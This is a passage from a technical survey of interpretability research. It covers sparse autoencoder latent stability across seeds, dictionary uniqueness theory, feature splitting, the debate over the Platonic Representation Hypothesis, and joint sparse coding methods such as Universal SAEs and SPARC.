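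The percentage of shared latents depends heavily on the criterion. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three side by side: the average cosine with the best partner, the share of latents whose best partner exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count. Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser rule, which counts a latent as shared if any decoder direction in the other dictionary has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other 95. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

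Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable across seeds, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. Checking whether a latent reappears across seeds is therefore a useful way to catch descriptions that only sound plausible.

Shared starting weights may partly explain some earlier successes at matching features. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Features matched between adjacent layers in that collection may therefore agree more than they would if the dictionaries had started from different seeds.

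A high cosine also does not show that two latents do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a latent's contribution has the same effect on the output as removing its partner's. In DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with a high cosine.

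### Does more data help?

More data helps up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B and a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, the results were as follows:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 |
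|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only 2.2% of the latents passed the strict test. So a dictionary can be good enough to replace activations and still be a poor guide to individual features.

The middle column overstates the agreement. In another experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the encoder and decoder both matched a latent for the word "average" to one for mathematical formatting. In two of the three pairs they print as examples, the matched latents also have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. If the runs started from the same weights, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

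Training for longer does not remove the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests why. They prove that a dictionary trained on a random sample of the data will converge to the one trained on all of it if four conditions hold:

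- Both runs have the same objective.
- The average loss over the sample approaches the true average as the data grow.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- There is only one best solution, apart from the numbering of the latents.

More data helps with the second condition, but it cannot make the best solution unique or guarantee that training will find it.

Changing the sparsity rule has a larger effect. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an autoencoder that penalized the size of the latent values had only 0.3% unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for their main TopK setting. A JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns an activation threshold for each latent, explained 90% of the variance with 3.8% unstable latents, whereas a TopK dictionary that explained as much had 11.8%.

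The same researchers also built a more stable dictionary from several unstable ones. They pooled the directions from independent runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new dictionary from the directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, this method requires training all the source dictionaries first.

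### Unstable latents and their neighbours

If a single dictionary were enough to predict which latents are stable, the extra runs would be unnecessary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to make this prediction for Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. One of their predictors was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

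They found that crowded latents tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seemed to leave more freedom in where to place the directions. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Comparing how often each latent is active identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, while combining six statistics, including these two, identifies it 87% of the time.

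A crowded latent has more directions close to it, so it could pass a cosine threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by correlating activations. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches seem to be real. Perhaps the crowded regions hold the concepts that matter most to the model, so every run learns several latents for them.

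What happens to the latents that do not reappear? Often the other dictionary covers the same region of activation space with different directions. Take three dimensions, and let one dictionary have the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Let the other have

$$\tfrac13(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1)$$

These are also perpendicular and of length 1, and they span the same space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is $2/3 \approx 0.67$, so with a threshold of 0.7, none of the three would match.

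Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the main axes of the space spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other dictionaries well. They then created artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Their latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly recoverable. The experiment shows that confining features to a plane is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that this explains all unstable latents in real models.

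This result is consistent with the finding about crowding because the shared region in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. The roughly 1,600 unstable latents can lie far apart because they spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Whether there is one correct dictionary to find depends on the features and the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suppose that a network builds every activation from $M$ true directions, with at most $K$ of them active at once. They need two conditions. One is that different sparse codes always give clearly different activations. If $A$ is the matrix of true directions, there must be a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

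$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. The other is that the inputs are varied enough: every combination of $K$ features has to occur, at many different strengths.

Under these conditions, any dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly needs at least $K$ active latents. If it has fewer than $M$ directions, it needs at least $2K$ active latents for some inputs. If it has exactly $M$ directions and at most $K$ active latents, it is the true dictionary, though its latents may be in a different order.

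The toy dictionary from the introduction to sparse autoencoders, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, shows the trade-off. If every activation lies along one of these directions, then $M = 3$ and $K = 1$. Without the third direction, the dictionary can still reproduce every activation, but one along $(0.6, 0.8)$ needs two active latents instead of one.

The theorem also indicates when features learned separately may not match. Twenty features in a single plane, as in the artificial data, violate the first condition, because many different combinations of them add up to the same activation. Features that always occur together violate the second, because no input contains one without the other. A dictionary with more than $M$ directions need not be unique either, because it could have a latent for red buses in addition to its latents for red things and for buses.

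Researchers don't know $M$, and their dictionaries reproduce activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result for dictionaries that are too small. If the sparsity is right and no feature depends too closely on another, such a dictionary recovers the most common features, and larger dictionaries recover progressively rarer ones, so the features found by a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one.

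They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. For dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions in one model and 69% in the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 latents. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66%. Match rates between dictionaries trained on different collections of text ranged from 26% to 59%. For principal components, the axes of greatest variation in the data, the rate was usually 0% and never above 15%.

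These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two are hard to compare because neither of Peng and colleagues' criteria requires the encoder rows to match as well, and they studied a different kind of model. The theory also guarantees much less than they found. If feature frequency falls with the square of rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, that is on the order of 64, up to an unknown constant. The high persistence is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm that true features exist.

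### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes often divide the same concept differently. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary is spread over several in a larger one. Peng and colleagues give an example with words that begin with "a". The table shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated each latent:

| Dictionary and latent | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
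|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents, no. 108 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents, no. 1457 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 latents, no. 1794 | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 latents, no. 413 | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 latents, no. 183 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The small dictionary has one latent for all these words. In the larger one, latent 1457 still responds to "a" in general, but not to most of the words that have their own latent.

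A one-to-one assignment can pair latent 108 with only one of the four. The other three must go unmatched or take unrelated partners, although both dictionaries represent these words. Adding a similarity threshold can leave even more latents unmatched. If a latent splits evenly into four, its similarity to each part can be as low as 0.5, as in Suvorikova and colleagues' example, so a cutoff of 0.7 would leave all five unmatched. The best-partner rule works when matching from the larger dictionary to the smaller, since all four latents can match latent 108, but in the other direction it finds only one of them. Matching groups of latents, as Li and colleagues did with filters, avoids the problem but gives a less precise correspondence.

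Splitting is probably not the main reason why dictionaries trained from different seeds contain different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that when fewer latents are active, the dictionaries differ less, but absorption, a related fault in which a specialised latent takes over part of a broader one, becomes more common.

Peng and colleagues attribute splitting to the limit of $k$ active latents. A word that begins with "ab" has two features, "begins with a" and "begins with ab". If each has its own latent, the word uses two of the $k$ places. Merging the two directions into one latent saves a place, and latent 1794 seems to be such a mixture. Much larger dictionaries, also trained with a higher $k$, recovered the general "a" latent. The small dictionaries recovered it too when given the same $k$ as the largest ones.

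A higher $k$ keeps general concepts in one piece, but it can also make it harder to find the same latents in a second run. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80 in GPT-2, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 70M, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, but only 3% at $k = 256$, where most latents were rarely or never active.

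## Do different networks converge on the same representation?

Matching latents can only succeed if both networks represent the same things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives the main reason to expect this. It proposes that networks trained with different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and captions.

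### The argument for convergence

The argument starts from the premise that images and text are observations of the same events. A network that learns which observations tend to occur together therefore also learns something about which events do. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger and more capable networks should end up with similar representations:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves less choice.
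- If there is a best representation, a larger network can get closer to it.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They derive convergence for an idealized world of discrete events, in which every image or sentence identifies its event exactly. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. For a certain family of training objectives, the best representation $f$ satisfies

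$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose two events each make up 10% of all observations. By chance, they would occur together in 1% of pairs. If they do so in 4%, the logarithm is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. These frequencies are the same whether the network sees photographs or sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities.

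Real observations do not identify events so exactly. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they suggest that two modalities can align only to the extent that they share information. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that co-occurrence may differ between training sets, and that a few thousand dimensions may be too few to store the co-occurrences of billions of inputs. It is also unclear how far the formula applies to language models, which have a different objective.

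Other critics, including *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), accept that networks agree but do not accept the claim about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot determine what a representation is about. If a network responds in the same way to buses and trams, correlations do not show whether it represents "bus" and mistakes trams for buses, or represents "bus or tram". This objection matters less for feature alignment, which needs networks to agree with each other whether or not they are right about the world.

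### Comparing whole spaces

Huh and colleagues mainly measured neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, they found the $k$ most similar inputs in each network, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and counted how many appeared in both sets:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more benchmark tasks had representations more similar to each other. On 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, and more detailed captions increased this similarity. But the overlap between language and vision representations only reached 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

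Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities of all pairs of inputs, not just the nearest ones. Let $\bar K_A$ be the table of dot products between activations in network A, after subtracting the mean activation, and $\bar K_B$ the same table for network B. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B \rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A \rVert\, \lVert \bar K_B \rVert}$$

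The two measures can disagree. Suppose each network places six photographs along a line:

| | Two dogs | Two cats | Two cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Network B | 0, 1 | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap at $k = 1$ is perfect. The CKA is only 0.25, because in network B the cars lie between the dogs and the cats.

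Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the early layers of network A, convert the activation with a small trained map, and feed the result into the later layers of network B. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which an object classifier and a scene classifier still performed well when joined this way. Merullo and others later used a single linear map to connect a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images. But a trained map may stretch some directions and shrink others, so successful stitching does not show that the two networks' activation spaces have the same geometry.

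Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, do without a trained map. They choose some inputs as anchors, $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and describe every input by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\; \dots,\; \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big)$$

Here $e_x$ is the network's activation for input $x$. If an activation is $(3, 4)$ and the anchors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, its relative representation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Rotating the space by 90 degrees turns the activation into $(-4, 3)$ and the anchors into $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, but the relative representation stays the same. Networks of different widths also become comparable, because a relative representation has one number per anchor.

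Relative representations raised the average cosine between a word's vectors in two independently trained sets from 0.01 to 0.86, measured over 20,000 English words. Moschella and colleagues also trained a classifier on relative representations of English reviews and tested it on Spanish reviews from a separate Spanish network. With translated reviews as paired anchors, the classifier scored 83 out of 100, compared with 90 on English reviews and 44 when it used ordinary activations. It scored only 66 on Japanese reviews. Scores sometimes dropped more between image networks. A classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories scored 79 with the network it was trained on and between 31 and 48 with three others.

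The method assumes that separate training runs preserve the angles between activations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that whether this holds can depend on the training procedure. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders and checked whether each pair agreed on neighbours and distances to within a small tolerance. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs passed at any finite sample size. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the pairs agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more examples. Nonlinear image networks were less sensitive to the training procedure, and with 250,000 training images they agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

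### Agreement by chance

Unrelated networks can get high scores on some of these measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, both of which get worse as networks grow.

One is width. If the inputs of one network are shuffled so that the pairs no longer match, the expected CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n - 1}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which each network's activations are spread. For 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.05 if both effective dimensions are 50 and about 0.20 if both are 200. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on the networks at all.

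The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and two with twice as many layers give 1,152. The highest score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, even if all the scores are noise.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, in the same way for every layer.
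2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that separates off the top 5% of the results.
4. Convert the real highest score $s$ into $\max\big(0, (s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)\big)$.

The correction can reverse the order of two model pairs. For example, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.31.

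Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

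The loss of the CKA trend may be partly a product of the correction. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. If that chance level rises quickly with model size, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. They tested four families of language models and measured the rank correlation between size and CKA:

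| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In comparisons of only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. These trends are fragile because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and because the results depended heavily on how the activations were prepared. Without the usual clipping of extreme values, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. It therefore remains open whether whole spaces converge.

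### Neighbours or distances?

Neighbour overlap is a local measure and CKA is a global one. They also differ in that neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences by using a global counterpart to neighbour overlap, which counts the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of $n - 1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length.

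To bring in distances, they gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two networks disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{t}\right)$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and $t$ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t = 1$, 0.39 at $t = 0.1$ and almost 0 at $t = 0.01$. Averaged over the same 204 model pairs, the remaining agreement was:

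| Tolerance $t$ | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. A more informative result is that agreement also rose less steeply with model capability as the rule became stricter. This happened for both neighbours and trees, so You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs at both scales, and much less on distances.

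The spanning tree may not be a good test of global structure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two networks' trees shared. This probably explains much of the 0.968 correlation that You and colleagues found between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched better in larger models.

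Shi and colleagues tested whether the networks put all the distances in the same order but on different scales. They looked for a single increasing function that would convert one network's distances into the other's. The best such function explained at most about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a straight line did. Vision and language models therefore also differ in which pairs of inputs they place further apart.

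### Larger collections of inputs

With only 1,024 inputs, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a truck may be the nearest neighbour of a car in two networks only because the collection contains nothing more similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. The nearest neighbour could then be a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same model of car for the language model.

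For DINOv2 and a language model, the overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in the larger collection. Pairs of networks for the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so the collection's size did not make agreement impossible. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when $k$ was always 1% of the collection, which is about the share that ten neighbours made up in the original experiment. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories.

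Shi and colleagues object that if $k$ stays fixed while the collection grows, the score compares the networks at shorter and shorter distances, so it falls at least partly because the scale changes. This explains the fall but does not support the strong version of the hypothesis, because identical representations would agree at every scale.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They tested 55 models and fitted a line to the ones from the original study. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, this line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks of ordinary language understanding and prediction.

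Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap between vision and language models. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement between the two, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. With detailed captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its value between vision models. For a rank correlation over all pairwise distances, which gives more weight to fine differences, the equivalent figure was only 51–58%. Language models agreed closely with each other about the fine structure, and so did vision models, so this structure is not just noise, and the two modalities seem to organize it differently.

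### Sparse codes and dense activations

If networks share concepts but combine them differently, their sparse codes might agree better than their activations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the same hidden causes produce both the images and the text, and that only a few of these causes are present in each input.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 representations from language models, text and image encoders, and models such as CLIP. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents on each and discarded latents that were active on more than 10% of inputs or on almost none. They computed neighbour overlap at $k = 10$, once from the activations and once from the codes. They compared each code only with other codes from the same network, so the latents did not have to correspond across networks.

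The codes usually agreed better than the activations, especially across modalities. The vision models called MAE, which had aligned unusually poorly with the others, mostly caught up. There were exceptions:

- Some pairs within one modality agreed less, including some image encoders from models such as CLIP.
- Pairs of language models and pairs of text encoders gained little, because their activations already agreed closely.
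- At $k = 100$, a tenth of each sample of 1,000 inputs, overlap consistently fell.

Part of the gain may come from centring the activations rather than from sparsity. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting the mean activation alone improved agreement for every pair of models, and their autoencoders also subtract an offset that starts at the mean. A comparison with centred activations would show how much sparsity adds.

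Their explanation is that each input has the same small set of attributes in every network, but each network represents those attributes with its own directions and strengths. Two inputs with many attributes in common will be close in any good network. How close they are depends on the strengths, so two networks can give an input the same neighbours but at different distances. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this when noise and interference between directions are small.

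### From neighbourhoods to single latents

Autoencoders can learn different latents even when the spaces they are trained on agree perfectly. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents can differ between two autoencoders trained on the same layer of one network, where the activations are identical and neighbour overlap and CKA are therefore both 1. Neighbour overlap, CKA and relative representations don't change when the space is rotated, so they contain no information about which directions an autoencoder will learn.

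Bangachev and colleagues tested single latents by choosing the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. That total was thousands of standard deviations above the totals from the same procedure on shuffled inputs. This rules out chance, but it does not show that most latents have a close counterpart, because the shuffled totals vary so little that even a modest correlation could be that far above them.

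Conversely, individual latents can match even when neighbourhoods do not. Suppose a vision model and a language model both have a latent for buses, but the vision model's other latents are mostly about colour and the language model's are mostly about history. The nearest neighbours of a red bus would be red objects in the vision model and old vehicles in the language model, even though the two bus latents would be active on the same image-caption pairs.

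Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that latents for broad categories are the most likely to have counterparts across modalities, while latents for a car's pose or exact model are less likely to. Rare concepts may also be harder to match. When Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text encoders on single English words, agreement was lower for rarer words, and the drop was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency.

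## How does training one sparse code for several networks work?

In joint training, researchers make several networks use one sparse code from the start, so they don't have to match features across finished dictionaries. Each network keeps its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 17, should stand for the same concept in all of them.

The usual way to achieve this is to make cross-reconstruction a training goal as well as a test. If latent 17 activates on dog faces in DINO, then CLIP's direction for latent 17 has to fit pictures of dog faces too, or the reconstruction of CLIP's activations from DINO's code will be poor. Training therefore needs paired data.

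### Universal SAEs

Thasarathan and colleagues call their method a Universal Sparse Autoencoder, or Universal SAE. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick one network $i$ at random.
2. Use its encoder to compute a TopK code for each activation in a batch.
3. Pass these codes through the decoders of all $M$ networks, including network $i$.
4. Compare each result with that network's real activations and add up the errors.
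5. Adjust the encoder and decoder of network $i$ to reduce the sum, and leave the other networks' encoders and decoders as they are.

The sum in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \big\rVert$$

where $A^{(j)}$ holds network $j$'s activations, one row per image patch, $Z^{(i)}$ holds the codes from network $i$, and the rows of $D^{(j)}$ are network $j$'s decoder directions.

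Picking one encoder per step is a compromise, because using every encoder and decoder takes a lot of memory, and picking one of each at random makes training converge slowly.

Step 5 means that a decoder changes only when the code comes from its own network, so errors in reconstructing other networks change only the encoder that produced the code. Suppose a training step picks DINO, the image shows a dog, and DINO's encoder activates latent 17. If SigLIP's direction for latent 17 currently stands for keypads, the error for SigLIP will be large. The update then makes DINO's encoder less likely to use latent 17 for dogs and more likely to use a latent whose SigLIP direction fits.

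### What three vision networks have in common

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a Universal SAE with 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised vision transformer (ViT), using ImageNet photographs. They first standardized each network's activations so that no network would count more in the summed error just because its activations were larger.

Thasarathan and colleagues report an R² of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT when the code comes from the network itself. Sharing the code lowers R² only slightly, by at most about 0.1 compared with separate dictionaries. When the code comes from another network, R² ranges from 0.25 to 0.45 and averages 0.33, so it explains about half as much variance as the network's own code.

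The code also works on other kinds of pictures, though less well. On close-ups of textures and photographs of celebrities, R² from each network's own code fell to between 0.45 and 0.54 for SigLIP and the ViT, and to 0.69 and 0.75 for DINOv2. A latent for animals' lower jaws also responded to human jaws.

Many latents are active about equally often in all three networks. More than 1,000 have the highest possible firing entropy. A second group has an entropy of about 0.6, which is typical of latents that only two of the three networks use. Latents are less often active on the same patches across networks. Among the 1,000 latents that matter most for reconstruction, the average co-fire proportion was 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2. About a hundred latents reached 0.5 to 0.8.

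Are the shared latents also the important ones? Thasarathan and colleagues measured a latent's importance by its energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction:

$$\text{Energy}(k) = \big\lVert \bar z_k\, d_k \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar z_k$ is the latent's average activation over all patches and $d_k$ is its decoder direction. The correlation between energy and the number of co-fires was 0.63 over all latents and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

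Part of this correlation arises because both quantities, by definition, increase with how often a latent is active. For example, two latents might each have a strength of 5 when active and co-fire half of those times. If one is active on 1% of patches and the other on 10%, their average activations are 0.05 and 0.5. The second latent then has 100 times the energy and 10 times as many co-fires, although the two are equally universal. Correlating energy with the co-fire proportion would be a better test.

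Thasarathan and colleagues also looked for the Universal SAE's latents in dictionaries they had trained on each network separately. They found counterparts (decoder cosine above 0.5) for 23% of latents in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the ViT. Random directions had no counterparts. The latents that co-fired most matched better, with an average cosine of 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in the ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP.

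They take the low percentages as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be true, but separately trained dictionaries disagree on many latents even when trained on the same network, so some of the mismatch would occur anyway. Comparing two separately trained dictionaries for each network, with the same cutoff, would show how much joint training adds.

Some latents were active almost only in DINOv2, and many of these had to do with space:

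- lines that converge on a vanishing point
- scenes tilted to the left or to the right
- groups of objects at different depths
- ground that slopes uphill
- corners and top faces of box-shaped objects

Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these to DINOv2's training on different views of one image and on hidden patches. SigLIP had its own latents that combined pictures with writing. One responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", even though the experiment used only SigLIP's image encoder.

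### Drawing one latent in several networks

A shared code also lets researchers compare how networks represent the same concept. Activation maximization is an older technique that starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step until a chosen unit is as active as possible. Thasarathan and colleagues do this for one latent in every network at once, which they call coordinated activation maximization. For latent $k$, each network $i$ gets its own image:

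$$x_\star^{(i)} = \arg\max_x \; z_k^{(i)}(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$ penalizes unnatural images, which would otherwise often win, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

The images for latents such as curves, crosses and keypads were recognizable in all three networks but not identical. Simple patterns were larger for DINOv2, and its latent for curves was more active on large curves than on small ones. Some of the images for a latent that responded to brown grass in photographs also contained birds. Such differences would be easy to miss in a list of photographs that activate the latent, because grass and birds often appear together in real pictures.

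### SPARC: choosing the latents together

In a Universal SAE, each network selects its own latents, so DINO can activate latents 3 and 8 on an image while CLIP activates 5 and 9. Only the reconstruction error discourages this mismatch. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues designed SPARC to prevent it by selecting one set of latents for all the networks.

Each stream's encoder gives every latent a score, as in an ordinary TopK autoencoder. SPARC adds up each latent's scores across the streams, selects the $k$ latents with the highest sums, and uses those same latents for every stream. Each stream keeps its own scores for the selected latents, with negative scores set to zero.

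Take two streams, four latents and $k = 2$:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Highest two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1 and 2 |
| Stream B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3 and 4 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1 and 3 |

With separate selection, the codes would be $(3.0, 2.0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1.9, 2.2)$, which share no active latent. With shared selection, they are $(3.0, 0, 1.8, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0, 1.9, 0)$. Latent 3 is selected because it scores fairly high in both streams, although it ranks only third in stream A. Stream B's code no longer includes latent 4, its strongest, and instead includes latent 1, which hardly applies to it.

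The two streams can have different active latents. If latent 1 had a score of −0.4 in stream B, its sum would be 2.6 and SPARC would still select it, but its value in stream B would be zero.

The sum also depends on the scale of each stream's scores. If stream B's scores were ten times as large, the sums would be 5.0, 7.0, 20.8 and 22.1, and SPARC would select latents 3 and 4, the same ones stream B would select by itself. Ognev and colleagues criticize SPARC for this dependence on scale and for reconstructing less well when only one network is available to select the latents.

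The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s} E\big(x^s, D_s(z^s)\big) + \lambda \sum_{s \neq t} E\big(x^t, D_t(z^s)\big)$$

$E$ is the squared error, normalized so that streams with large activations do not dominate. The first sum covers self-reconstruction and the second covers cross-reconstruction. With three streams, the first sum has three terms and the second has six.

Shared selection determines which latents are active, and cross-reconstruction encourages them to have similar strengths across streams for the same input. In the example, stream B's own code adds 0.2 times its direction for latent 1, but stream A's code would make stream B's decoder add 3.0 times that direction. This would produce a large cross-reconstruction error, which training reduces by bringing the two strengths closer together. The strengths can still differ, and the remaining differences show how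 strongly each network represents the concept.

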